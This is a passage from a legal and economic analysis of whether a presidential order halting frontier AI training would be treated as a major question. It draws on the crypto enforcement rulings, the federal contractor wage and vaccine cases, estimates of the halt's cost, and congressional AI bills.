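Judge Jed Rakoff rejected Terraform's major questions argument in July 2023. He thought ranking crypto with the energy and tobacco industries, the subjects of *West Virginia* and *Brown & Williamson*, would ignore reality. Judge Katherine Polk Failla, of the same federal trial court in Manhattan, agreed with him in Coinbase's case in March 2024. She accepted that the crypto industry was sizable and important, but wrote that it could not compare with what had triggered the doctrine in the Supreme Court, such as the energy market and the $430 billion of student debt.

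The student debt comparison is puzzling at first, because $1 trillion is more than twice $430 billion. Coinbase had already complained that Rakoff's ruling did not discuss the eviction case or the student loan case, which the Supreme Court had decided a month before the ruling.

The comparison makes sense if the figures measure different things. The government's plan would have canceled $430 billion of debt, and the $50 billion in the eviction case was a proxy for the ban's cost to landlords. The trillion dollars was the market value of all existing tokens, which the SEC's lawsuit would not have canceled. Coinbase would have needed to show how much of that value the government's action put at risk. Failla didn't explain her comparison this way, and her opinion would have been stronger if she had.

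Market value is also an unstable measure. Coinbase's lawyers cited $1 trillion in 2023. According to the law firm O'Melveny, Cumberland, a trading firm that the SEC also sued, later cited more than $1.5 trillion and noted that the value had once been $3 trillion. Ryan VanGrack, a Coinbase executive, then used the $3 trillion figure in Senate testimony. If market value decided the matter, the same reading of a statute could raise a major question one year but not the next.

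AI developers would have the same difficulty if they relied on their companies' valuations. A valuation mostly reflects hopes about future profits, and a judge can't easily tell how much of it a six-month delay would destroy. Money that the developers have already spent on chips and data centers is better evidence, because an accountant can estimate the cost of an order that leaves the chips idle. Crypto companies had much less evidence of that kind, since the trillion dollars was the market value of tokens.

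Failla thought it perhaps more important than crypto's size that the SEC was not transforming its own authority. Congress had put the agency in charge of securities markets much larger than crypto, and had defined securities broadly enough to catch novel and irregular schemes. The SEC had spent decades applying that definition to new products one lawsuit at a time. If it won, the companies selling the tokens would have to follow the same securities laws as everyone else. Rakoff similarly wrote that a doctrine meant for exceptional circumstances should not disrupt the routine work that Congress expected the SEC to do.

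Failla gave little weight to the bills in Congress. She wrote that the SEC had to enforce the law as it stood, whatever Congress might be considering. This is hard to reconcile with Roberts's use of failed climate bills in *West Virginia*, unless the difference is that Congress had repeatedly rejected those bills but was still working on crypto. She discussed Gensler's testimony only when she considered whether Coinbase had received fair warning, and found that a 2017 report and 2019 guidance from the SEC had warned the industry clearly enough. When she rejected the major questions argument, she considered the enforcement action before her and did not take up the handbags and paintings.

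No appeals court reviewed either ruling. Rakoff decided in December 2023 that Terraform's tokens were securities, and the company and Kwon agreed to pay about $4.5 billion after a jury found them liable for fraud in April 2024. In January 2025 Failla let Coinbase seek an early appeal, and the company took its major questions argument to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The SEC dropped the lawsuit the next month, after President Trump had taken office and the agency's leadership had changed. Trial judges in Washington and San Francisco had also rejected the argument in the SEC's cases against the exchanges Binance and Kraken, and the SEC dropped those cases in 2025 too.

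### What separates a training halt from crypto enforcement

Government lawyers defending a halt would cite Judges Rakoff and Failla to argue that regulating a very valuable new industry is not automatically a major question. This would help their case, but the rulings rest on facts that a halt would mostly lack.

The SEC had a test from 1946 and a long record of applying it to unfamiliar investments. No president has a similar record of using the DPA, IEEPA or ECRA to forbid a company to run a computation on its own machines. A government lawyer could argue that these laws, like the securities laws, are worded broadly so that officials can deal with things Congress did not foresee. Failla accepted that reasoning for the SEC, but the SEC was doing its usual work of deciding whether a product was a security and requiring the seller to register and disclose. With a halt to AI training, both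 the activity and the kind of government action would be new.

Making a company follow rules also differs from making it stop. Coinbase disputed that this difference existed in its own case, arguing that the SEC offered no workable way for a crypto exchange to register, so enforcement would shut down trading in the tokens. Failla described the outcome as requiring sales to comply with longstanding laws, which assumes that they could. A developer facing a general halt would not need to make Coinbase's argument, because it could not keep training while complying with the order. The single-developer halt is somewhat closer to ordinary enforcement, since the company could resume once it had fixed the fault.

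The SEC needed a judge to agree that the tokens were securities before it could make Coinbase do anything, whereas a halt ordered by the President would bind developers at once and they would have to ask a judge to lift it. Failla supported her view by citing an Idaho ruling about the Federal Trade Commission, in which the judge reasoned that an agency that sues is only asking a court to interpret and apply a statute. The government could use that reasoning if it sued a single developer for an injunction halting training, but not if it relied on an order that takes effect on the President's signature.

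Coinbase's reply brief contains the best answer to any claim that action against one company can't be major. The SEC had argued that the doctrine does not apply when an agency merely enforces the law. Coinbase answered that every kind of agency action has to stay within the agency's statute. It cited a 2016 opinion by Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, which rejected the Labor Department's new reading of a wage law in a dispute over a single case. It added that enforcement is worse than a rule in one way, because an agency announces a rule in advance and applies it to everyone, but can choose whom to sue after the fact. If the FDA had sued a few cigarette companies instead of writing its tobacco rule, Coinbase said, the Supreme Court would surely still have stepped in.

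That hypothetical is persuasive, and Failla's ruling doesn't really contradict it. She relied on the SEC's long practice and the breadth of the securities laws, and the FDA had neither kind of support in the tobacco case. Naming only one developer would therefore not protect a halt order that rested on a surprising reading of the DPA. The order would be safer if it applied a power that officials had already used against individual companies for similar reasons.

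### Two orders under one procurement law

The Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act, is meant to give the government an "economical and efficient" system for buying goods and services. It lets the President prescribe policies he considers necessary to carry it out. Presidents have used it to impose conditions on companies that want federal contracts. Lyndon Johnson required contractors not to discriminate in employment, Jimmy Carter expected them to follow his guidelines on wages and prices, and Barack Obama set a minimum wage of $10.10 an hour for work on new contracts.

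President Biden used the act to impose two larger conditions on contractors in 2021. In April he ordered a $15 minimum wage for workers on federal contracts, starting in January 2022. In September he ordered contractors to follow COVID-19 safety guidance, which required vaccination for employees working on the contracts and many others who shared a workplace with them. States and companies challenged both orders, and several appeals courts had to decide whether a law about efficient purchasing authorized them.

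| Appeals court | Vaccination requirement | $15 minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana, Mississippi) | Against the government, 2022 | For the government, 2025 |
| Sixth Circuit (Kentucky and three other states) | Against the government, 2023 | No ruling |
| Ninth Circuit (California and other western states) | For the government, 2023; later vacated | Against the government, 2024 |
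| Tenth Circuit (Colorado and neighboring states) | No ruling | For the government, 2024 |
| Eleventh Circuit (Georgia, Florida, Alabama) | Against the government, 2022 | No ruling |

On vaccination, the courts disagreed about whether the doctrine applied at all. In *Mayes v. Biden*, according to Jacobi and Monast, the Ninth Circuit held categorically that it does not cover the President's "proprietary" actions, those he takes as manager of the government's own business. On this view, the President may require the government's suppliers to meet certain standards, as a private company can with its own suppliers. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits reached the opposite conclusion in *Louisiana v. Biden*, *Kentucky v. Biden* and *Georgia v. President*.

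The three courts had a strong practical argument. Federal contractors employ about a fifth of American workers, so a condition in their contracts can affect as many people as a regulation would. The vaccination order covered only some of those workers, but they included many who did no government work. The Fifth Circuit also worried that if the President could order anything that kept contractors' employees healthy and at work, he might order them to lose weight. No earlier president had used the act to require a medical procedure, and an employee can't undo a vaccination at the end of the working day.

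The wage order was much smaller. The Labor Department estimated that it would raise pay for about 327,000 workers in the first year and cost employers roughly $1.7 billion a year. That cost is far below the sums in the Supreme Court's cases, and presidents had made similar demands before. In *Bradford v. Department of Labor*, a Colorado rafting company objected to paying its guides the new minimum on trips across federal land. The Tenth Circuit ruled for the government and found no major question. The Fifth Circuit also upheld the wage order in the Texas case, just over two years after it blocked the vaccination requirement.

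These outcomes suggest that under the same statute, the doctrine depends on how many people an order affects, how much it costs, and whether presidents have done something like it before. The kind of demand matters too, since pay is an ordinary subject for a contract, while vaccination was a bitterly disputed public health measure that the Supreme Court had already blocked at other large employers. The vaccination and wage orders differed in all these respects, so it is impossible to say which mattered most.

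The Ninth Circuit ruled for the government on the contractor vaccination order but against it on the contractor minimum wage order in *Nebraska v. Su*, even though the vaccination order was larger and more controversial. Different judges sat on the two cases, which probably explains part of the difference. The judges in the wage case did not need the major questions doctrine, because they read the Procurement Act in the ordinary way and concluded that its statement of purpose, about economy and efficiency, did not itself give the President power to set a minimum wage. A president can therefore lose on ordinary statutory interpretation, as Biden did, even if an order is not a major question.

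These rulings give little support to a halt under the DPA. When the President stops a company from training a model in its own data center, he is not acting as its customer, so even the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Mayes* wouldn't exempt the order from the major questions doctrine. A plurality of the Supreme Court also applied the doctrine to the President's own tariff orders in 2026, which makes it harder to argue that the doctrine doesn't cover the President.

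The president could instead refuse to buy from any developer that started a training run above 10^26 operations in the next six months. Developers could then keep training if they were willing to lose the government's business. But a training run for a commercial model may have nothing to do with what the government is buying, and a condition that governs the rest of a company's work looks more like the vaccination order than the wage order. The wage order also followed Obama's $10.10 minimum, while this condition would have no similar predecessor.

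### How far these rulings bind other judges

Rulings by trial judges such as Rakoff and Failla bind no one outside the case, though other judges may follow them if they find the reasoning convincing. An appeals court's ruling binds the trial courts in its region, but *Mayes* no longer does. Biden ended the vaccination requirement in May 2023, and the Ninth Circuit vacated its decision that December because there was nothing left to decide. The rulings against the requirement in the other three circuits remain precedent. Trump revoked the $15 wage order in March 2025, two months after the Supreme Court declined to hear the rafting company's appeal.

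Judges within one region don't always apply the doctrine alike either. Jacobi and Monast quote legal scholar Natasha Brunstein's survey of lower-court decisions, which found that many judges seem to treat the doctrine as "a grab bag of factors" from which they choose. Even judges who agreed on what should trigger it measured those triggers differently. The Seventh Circuit admitted in 2024 that the doctrine's precise contours "remain hazy". A prediction based on a handful of rulings about tokens and contractors therefore deserves only modest confidence.

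The choice of court would matter to both sides. A developer based in California could sue there, in the Ninth Circuit, or in Washington, D.C. One with a data center in Texas could probably sue in Texas, where trial judges are bound by the Fifth Circuit's vaccination ruling that the doctrine applies to presidential orders. The government would cite the same court's wage ruling, but it would have to explain why an order halting a company's main research is comparable to one raising pay by a few dollars an hour.

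## A general training halt: spending, revenue and market value

Developers challenging a general halt would probably begin with the size of the AI industry, which is much bigger than the crypto industry was when Judge Failla ruled against Coinbase. But size alone did not help Coinbase, and a judge who followed Failla would ask how much money the order itself put at risk. A training halt would put far less at risk than the industry's total, because today's models would stay on sale and many of the chips could be used for other work.

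In earlier cases, the Supreme Court used $50 billion to gauge the cost of the eviction ban and considered a plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt. Neither figure is a legal threshold, but lawyers on both sides would cite them for comparison.

### Spending on data centers and chips

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on data centers, chips and other lasting assets in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which adds up the companies' guidance after their third-quarter results. The total was at least $640 billion in January and as much as $745 billion in July. It fell in October because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion. Microsoft blamed late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers, so the cut is not a sign of weaker demand.

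The four companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reported. SpaceX, which owns xAI and is not one of the four, plans to spend $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua.

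Only part of this money is for frontier training. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and all four companies also build data centers for ordinary cloud customers and for their own search, shopping or social media services. A halt would not restrict any of that, or the computing that serves existing AI models.

Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) divides the data center figure into $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds and other businesses. Adding these sums to the companies' capital expenditure would count much of the same money twice. Nvidia has also promised to buy $390 billion of supplies and capacity, and would still owe its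 suppliers if a halt reduced its orders.

### What AI adds to US growth

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Developers would like to credit AI with a large part of that growth. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) relayed a report that AI could be driving about a third of growth. The economist Dean Baker went further on investment, writing after the government's first estimate for the third quarter that investment growth was "almost entirely an AI story" (Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*).

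Imports reduce the amount that AI investment adds to GDP. When a company buys a chip made in Taiwan and installs it in Texas, investment and imports rise by the same amount, and statisticians subtract imports because GDP measures only domestic production. Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) estimates that in the third quarter, buying computers and software added roughly as much to growth as importing computers and semiconductors took away. The comparison leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations, which his data don't list separately. That work is domestic, and a halt might well reduce it.

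Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* cites the analysis firm Eyler's estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off third-quarter US GDP growth. That figure includes the imports subtracted from GDP but leaves out the matching investment added to it, so it doesn't show that AI is slowing the economy. Kommersant also reports that data center companies bought equipment early to avoid tariffs due on December 4, which makes the quarter unusual.

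Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth* gives a steadier measure. It puts the rise in AI-related capital spending since early 2020 at about 1.2% of GDP, compared with 1.5% over the same stretch of the 1990s internet boom. In an economy of a little over $30 trillion, that is somewhat less than $400 billion a year. Most people would call that a significant share of the economy, but it includes chips that serve customers rather than train models. The growth figures would therefore help developers' case less than the headlines suggest.

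### What the developers earn

The most reliable revenue figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement the company filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, and from its later amendments. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not vouch for the filing's accuracy, but investors can sue over false statements in it, so the company has good reason to be careful.

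Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second, and its operating loss was $567 million. Its run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, reached $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier (The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026)). Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) attributes most of the company's much larger net loss, $104 billion over nine months, to an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares, so the net loss is a poor measure of how the business is doing.

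OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, because its filing is still confidential. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the combined annual recurring revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion. Anthropic then had revenue of at least $46 billion a year, which would leave OpenAI with roughly half of the total. The estimate deserves caution, since the article also predicted a third-quarter profit of over $1 billion for Anthropic, which instead made an operating loss. If OpenAI sued over a halt, it would have to give a judge better numbers, probably under seal.

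### Training and serving

Developers disclose little about how they divide their computing between training models and running them for customers. Anthropic's filing is the best evidence available. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) worked out the split from it for the first half of each year:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
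| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $119 million | $640 million |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

In 2026, at least 66% of the bill went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% went to serving paying customers. The magazine estimated the free-access figure and the remainder attributed to training.

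A judge could not treat the whole 66% as training. Internal use includes Anthropic's own staff running Claude, for example to write code, and a general halt would not forbid that or small experiments on models well below the frontier. Anthropic also runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not publish how it divides that resource. Training is probably a smaller share of spending at OpenAI, which has a very large number of free users to serve, and at Google and Meta, which use the same data centers for search and advertising.

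If training stopped, developers would quickly use the first idle chips to serve paying customers. Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available computing, and it has been buying short-term capacity at higher prices to fill the gap. In the third quarter it took a $5 billion charge on such short-term commitments, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), an investor site's summary of the filing. In the first months of a halt, a developer's revenue might even rise.

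The difficulty is the amount of computing capacity a halt would free. If Anthropic moved half of its training, research and internal computing, about 33% of its total, to serving customers, its serving capacity would more than double, from 27% to 60% of the total. Anthropic's run rate grew by 14% in October, and at that pace demand would take about six months to catch up. But new capacity arrives every month under existing contracts, every other developer would be selling its idle chips at the same time, and prices would fall. Some of the demand also comes from customers who expect better models. Many training chips, but not all, would probably be put to other uses within a year at lower prices.

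Most of the developers' contracts would require them to keep paying during a halt. Anthropic's commitments came to $900.9 billion by November 10, Observer reported, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. About $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total was conditional or open to termination, according to AdValorem. The contracts with Google and Amazon set minimum payments that Anthropic owes even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. But Anthropic can leave its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice after early 2027. If it did, the loss would shift to SpaceXAI, which would have to find another customer.

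### A worked example

The following calculation estimates how much computing a general halt would stop in a year. Only the first two steps rest on published figures.

1. Anthropic pays $70.7 billion for computing and infrastructure over a year.
2. Two-thirds goes to training, research and internal use, as in the first half of 2026. That is about $47 billion.
3. The order forbids half of this, or about $23 billion. The other half is internal use and small experiments.
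4. Anthropic finds paying work for half of the chips this frees, and about $12 billion of computing goes unused.
5. The other four large developers (OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) together do three times as much frontier training as Anthropic.

On these assumptions, the order would stop about $93 billion of training a year across the five companies and leave about $47 billion of computing idle.

Government lawyers would change the weakest steps in this estimate. If the order forbade only a quarter of Anthropic's training, research and internal computing, and the other four developers together did only twice as much frontier training as Anthropic, the order would stop $35 billion of training a year. If three-quarters of the freed chips were put to other uses, the idle part would shrink to about $9 billion. These assumptions deliberately favor the government. Three of the other four developers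 are larger than Anthropic or have larger budgets, yet the estimate assumes that all four together train only twice as much as it does.

The result also depends on the starting figure, because Anthropic's bill is growing quickly. If the calculation started from what Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026, doubled to cover a year, every figure above would be about a quarter as large. Future payments are the better guide for an order that would apply from 2027 on, but the government would point out that nobody has spent that money yet.

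### Four ways to count

The value of the training that a halt would cancel is the most direct measure of what the halt forbids. Developers wouldn't lose all of that value, because the chips that would have done the training keep some of their own. The figures for the cautious and middle cases come from the worked example.

Stranded capital expenditure, a separate measure, is spending on assets that companies bought or ordered and can no longer use as planned. In the cautious case, a fifth of the four big companies' annual $730 billion is for frontier training and three-quarters of that can be put to other uses, which leaves about $37 billion a year stranded. In the middle case, two-fifths is for frontier training and half of that can be put to other uses, which leaves $146 billion a year stranded. Whatever the true shares, a halt would have to strand about 7% of the four companies' spending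 to reach $50 billion in a year, and about 59% to reach $430 billion.

Lost revenue would start at zero, because customers could keep using today's models, and would grow as the halt kept newer ones from being released. If Anthropic's run rate would have kept rising by $10 billion a month without a halt, and a halt removed half of that growth, Anthropic would lose $30 billion in revenue in the first year and $120 billion over two years. If only a quarter of the growth depended on new models, the losses would be $15 billion and $60 billion. These amounts exclude losses at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

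No one knows how much growth depends on new models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to improve its own AI. That would be strong evidence for the developers if only one company had to stop, but in a general halt American rivals would stop too, and the remaining threat would come from foreign developers. The loss of cheaper service would be more certain. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, released in September, cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, according to Tom's Hardware, and gains of that kind come partly from training new models.

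For market value, the cautious case is a 1% fall in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, which would be a loss of about $530 billion. This assumes the index is worth about $53 trillion, its value after it lost 8.6%, or $5 trillion, in the week to November 20, according to ot.gr's *Wall Street* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The middle case is $2.5 trillion, the amount US stocks lost on November 5 when investors feared a slowdown in AI spending, according to webindia123's *AI investment fears wipe out $2.5 trillion from US markets* (2026), which cites CNN.

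| | Cautious case, first year | Cautious case, two years | Middle case, two years | Reaches $430 billion in the middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs canceled | $35 billion | $70 billion | $187 billion | In the fifth year |
| Capital expenditure stranded | $37 billion | $73 billion | $292 billion | Near the end of the third year |
| Revenue lost, Anthropic only | $15 billion | $60 billion | $120 billion | Late in the fourth year |
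| Market value lost | $530 billion | $530 billion | $2,500 billion | At once |

The two-year figures assume no growth in spending after the first year, although all the forecasts point to growth. The rows also overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. For example, a developer's canceled training run and a data center's stranded chip can be the same loss. Double counting is also easy because AI companies have "mutual commitments and interlinked ownerships," which the European Central Bank has warned about, according to Daily Sabah's *'Huge repricing'*.

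On assumptions that favor the government, canceled training, stranded spending and lost revenue would each exceed the eviction case's $50 billion in the second year but not in the first. The outcome therefore depends on how far ahead a judge looks, and the government would find it hard to insist on a single year when the order has no end date. In *West Virginia*, the forecast of lost GDP ran 25 years ahead, though the Court only reported it. The government would reply that the President could lift the halt at any time, but that is true of almost any executive action, and the order would not require him to.

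The student loan plan's $430 billion is harder to reach. On cautious assumptions, canceled training and stranded spending would each take about twelve years to reach it, and only the loss in market value would do so in the first year. To argue that a halt is as large as the student loan plan, developers would have to either use the middle case and count several years, or persuade a judge to count share prices.

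### Whether market value should count

None of the Supreme Court's major questions decisions between 2000 and 2023 relied on the market value of the companies involved. The figures in those cases were compliance costs, debt, the number of people affected and federal spending. Even in the tobacco case, the Court described the industry's place in the economy, not its share prices. Coinbase asked lower courts to count the value of all crypto tokens, but the judges were not persuaded.

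AI companies make up a large part of the stock market, but how large depends on which companies are counted. Barclays estimated that chipmakers were about 13% of the S&P 500 by weight in November, ot.gr reported, and expected them to provide nearly two-thirds of its profit growth in 2027. Counting only chipmakers leaves out Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. *With AI Stocks Representing Half The S&P 500* (Scott, 2026) put the share of "AI-related companies" at nearly 50% on November 13. A share that high has to include companies that earn most of their money in other ways, so it is of little use for measuring the effect of a training halt. Analysts also follow the "Magnificent Seven" (Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Tesla), which includes a phone maker and a car maker.

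The argument for counting market value is that a share price is the market's estimate of a company's future profits, which a permanent ban on new models would take away. A court that looked only at current revenue would find that a halt costs nothing on the day it begins. Judges already use market prices elsewhere, for example to decide what the government must pay for land it takes. The Court accepted a proxy for landlords' costs in the eviction case, and developers could offer share prices as a similar proxy. The losses would also reach ordinary households. Baker thinks stock market gains have been driving consumer spending, so a deep fall would probably reduce it.

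US share prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026 without any halt, which is a strong argument against these points, though they have some force. The Magnificent Seven lost more than $4 trillion in about six weeks, according to an AFP analysis in Daily Sabah, while investors worried about spending, debt, the midterm elections and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang returned on November 23 and US stocks had their best day since April 2025, but the market was still $5 trillion below its peak, according to *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). An expert witness would have to make many assumptions to isolate the effect of a halt in such a market.

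Market values are so large that almost any event would meet a test based on them. Alphabet alone lost about half a trillion dollars in market value after an ordinary third-quarter earnings report, according to Finance.ua. That is more than the cost of the whole student loan plan. If a fall of that size made a question major, so would a successful antitrust suit against one large company, though courts have treated such suits as routine law enforcement for over a century.

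Estimates of even a single company's value differ. Observer calculated that Anthropic would be worth about $1.02 trillion at $78 a share, based on the shares outstanding after the offering. At that share count, its first-day peak of $115.10 would value it at about $1.5 trillion, but The New Indian Express' *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* reported that the company had passed $2 trillion. By the close on Friday, the day after the peak, the stock had fallen 23%, a loss of about $340 billion at Observer's share count.

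Finally, share prices already reflect the revenue that investors expect a company to earn, so adding lost revenue to lost market value counts the same money twice. The fairest use of share prices would be to check the other estimates. If developers claimed that a halt would cost them hundreds of billions of dollars, but their shares barely moved when the President announced it, a judge would have reason to doubt the claim.

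### Counting the benefits

The government would probably object that these tallies leave out the risks a halt is meant to reduce. Its best evidence might come from the developers themselves. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity and disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. Canceling $93 billion of training a year might look modest compared with a risk of that kind.

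A halt would also bring smaller economic benefits. Baker argues that the AI boom takes construction workers and chips away from other businesses, and he notes that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. A halt would relieve some of that pressure on supplies and prices.

The benefits of a halt probably would not help the government at the first step of the doctrine, where courts judge how important a decision is, because a large benefit makes a decision more important. If a halt really might prevent a catastrophe, then whether to order one is among the most significant choices a government could make, which supports the developers' argument. The Supreme Court has also counted gross amounts in earlier cases. Canceling student debt would have given borrowers roughly what it cost taxpayers, so its net effect on the country's wealth was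 far smaller than $430 billion, but the Court used the full figure. In the eviction case, tenants gained much of what landlords lost, and the Court looked at the landlords' side. When the Court blocked OSHA's vaccine-or-test rule, the majority knew of the estimate that the rule would save 6,500 lives and said that weighing such tradeoffs was not its job.

Avoided harm would matter more when developers asked a judge to suspend the halt during the case. Judges normally consider the public interest and the harm to each side when deciding such requests, so the government could argue that its evidence of danger outweighed the developers' losses from idle chips. But the judge would also consider who was likely to win the case, and on that question the major questions doctrine would still count against the government.

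## A general training halt: political controversy and what Congress has done

In *Gonzales v. Oregon*, the assisted suicide case, the Supreme Court treated a national debate as a reason to doubt that Congress had delegated a decision, even though very little money was at stake. Developers challenging a general halt could therefore point to political controversy as well as spending. To judge political significance, courts have considered public debate, congressional attention to a subject, failed bills, and officials' earlier statements that they lacked the power they later claimed. The evidence of public debate about AI is strong, but the evidence from Congress is weaker because by early December 2026 neither chamber had voted on a bill to stop frontier training.

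### Public debate

AI was a prominent issue in the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that 56% of voters, probably in the same poll, called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor". WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) reports that candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots.

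The exit poll is less useful to developers than it looks, because the question combined AI with data centers. A voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of losing control of AI could have given the same answer. Voters in many places also decided local ballot measures on data centers. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, counts roughly 45 measures, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed, while Crowell & Moring puts the number that passed above 40. Landes attributes the results mostly to worries about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so they show little about what voters think of training.

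In spring 2025, Gallup asked a more relevant question, and 80% of about 3,100 adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. But people who want such rules may not want a halt, and the survey is more than a year old.

Both sides of the argument over regulation have also paid for political campaigns. AI investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state rules, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favors safety rules. Both sides evidently expected politicians to make important decisions about AI.

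Developers' best evidence is the dispute over the pace of frontier development, because a halt would settle it. In early 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, collects both statements. An open letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, addressed the subject. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating with other countries.

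President Trump opposed such calls, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). At an event with technology executives that month, he said that the United States was ahead of China "and I want to keep it that way", according to McQue's *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most intellectual work. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to do so.

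Government lawyers could reply that most voters care more about jobs, bills and children than about training runs. That is probably true, but the Court in *Gonzales* did not ask how many voters considered assisted suicide their top concern. The President, a leading senator and the heads of several frontier companies have publicly disagreed about whether to slow frontier AI, and that would be enough for most judges to find the debate serious.

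### Which bills would stop training

Congress has clearly paid attention to AI, but that attention is harder to interpret because many of its AI measures deal with something other than training. The most lopsided vote concerned state law. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The vote left states free to regulate AI and did not affect the President's power over training. Developers could cite it to show that senators of both parties want a say in AI policy, and the government could cite it to show that the Senate did not want to leave the industry unregulated.

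The main measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Effect on frontier training | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pauses all advanced training until a new department has written rules | In committee since September |
| FRONTIER Act | Lets the Commerce Secretary suspend one developer's work on a model for a limited time | In committee since July; its Democratic co-author is rewriting it |
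| AI Kill Switch Act | Lets the Homeland Security Department order companies to slow or shut down dangerous systems | Announced in July; not passed |
| Senate safety draft | Lets the government block unsafe models | Talks stalled in September |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | None directly; stops data center construction | Not passed |
| Moratorium on state AI laws | None; limits what states may regulate | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1, in July 2025 |

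The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to a general halt. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The bill would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the hypothetical threshold halt, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had safety rules in place. After the pause, developers would still need government authorization for advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sanders' office.

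The FRONTIER Act has wider support. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July with members of both parties, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office. Most of the bill deals with audits, published safety plans and incident reports. But section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's work on a frontier model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack by the model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

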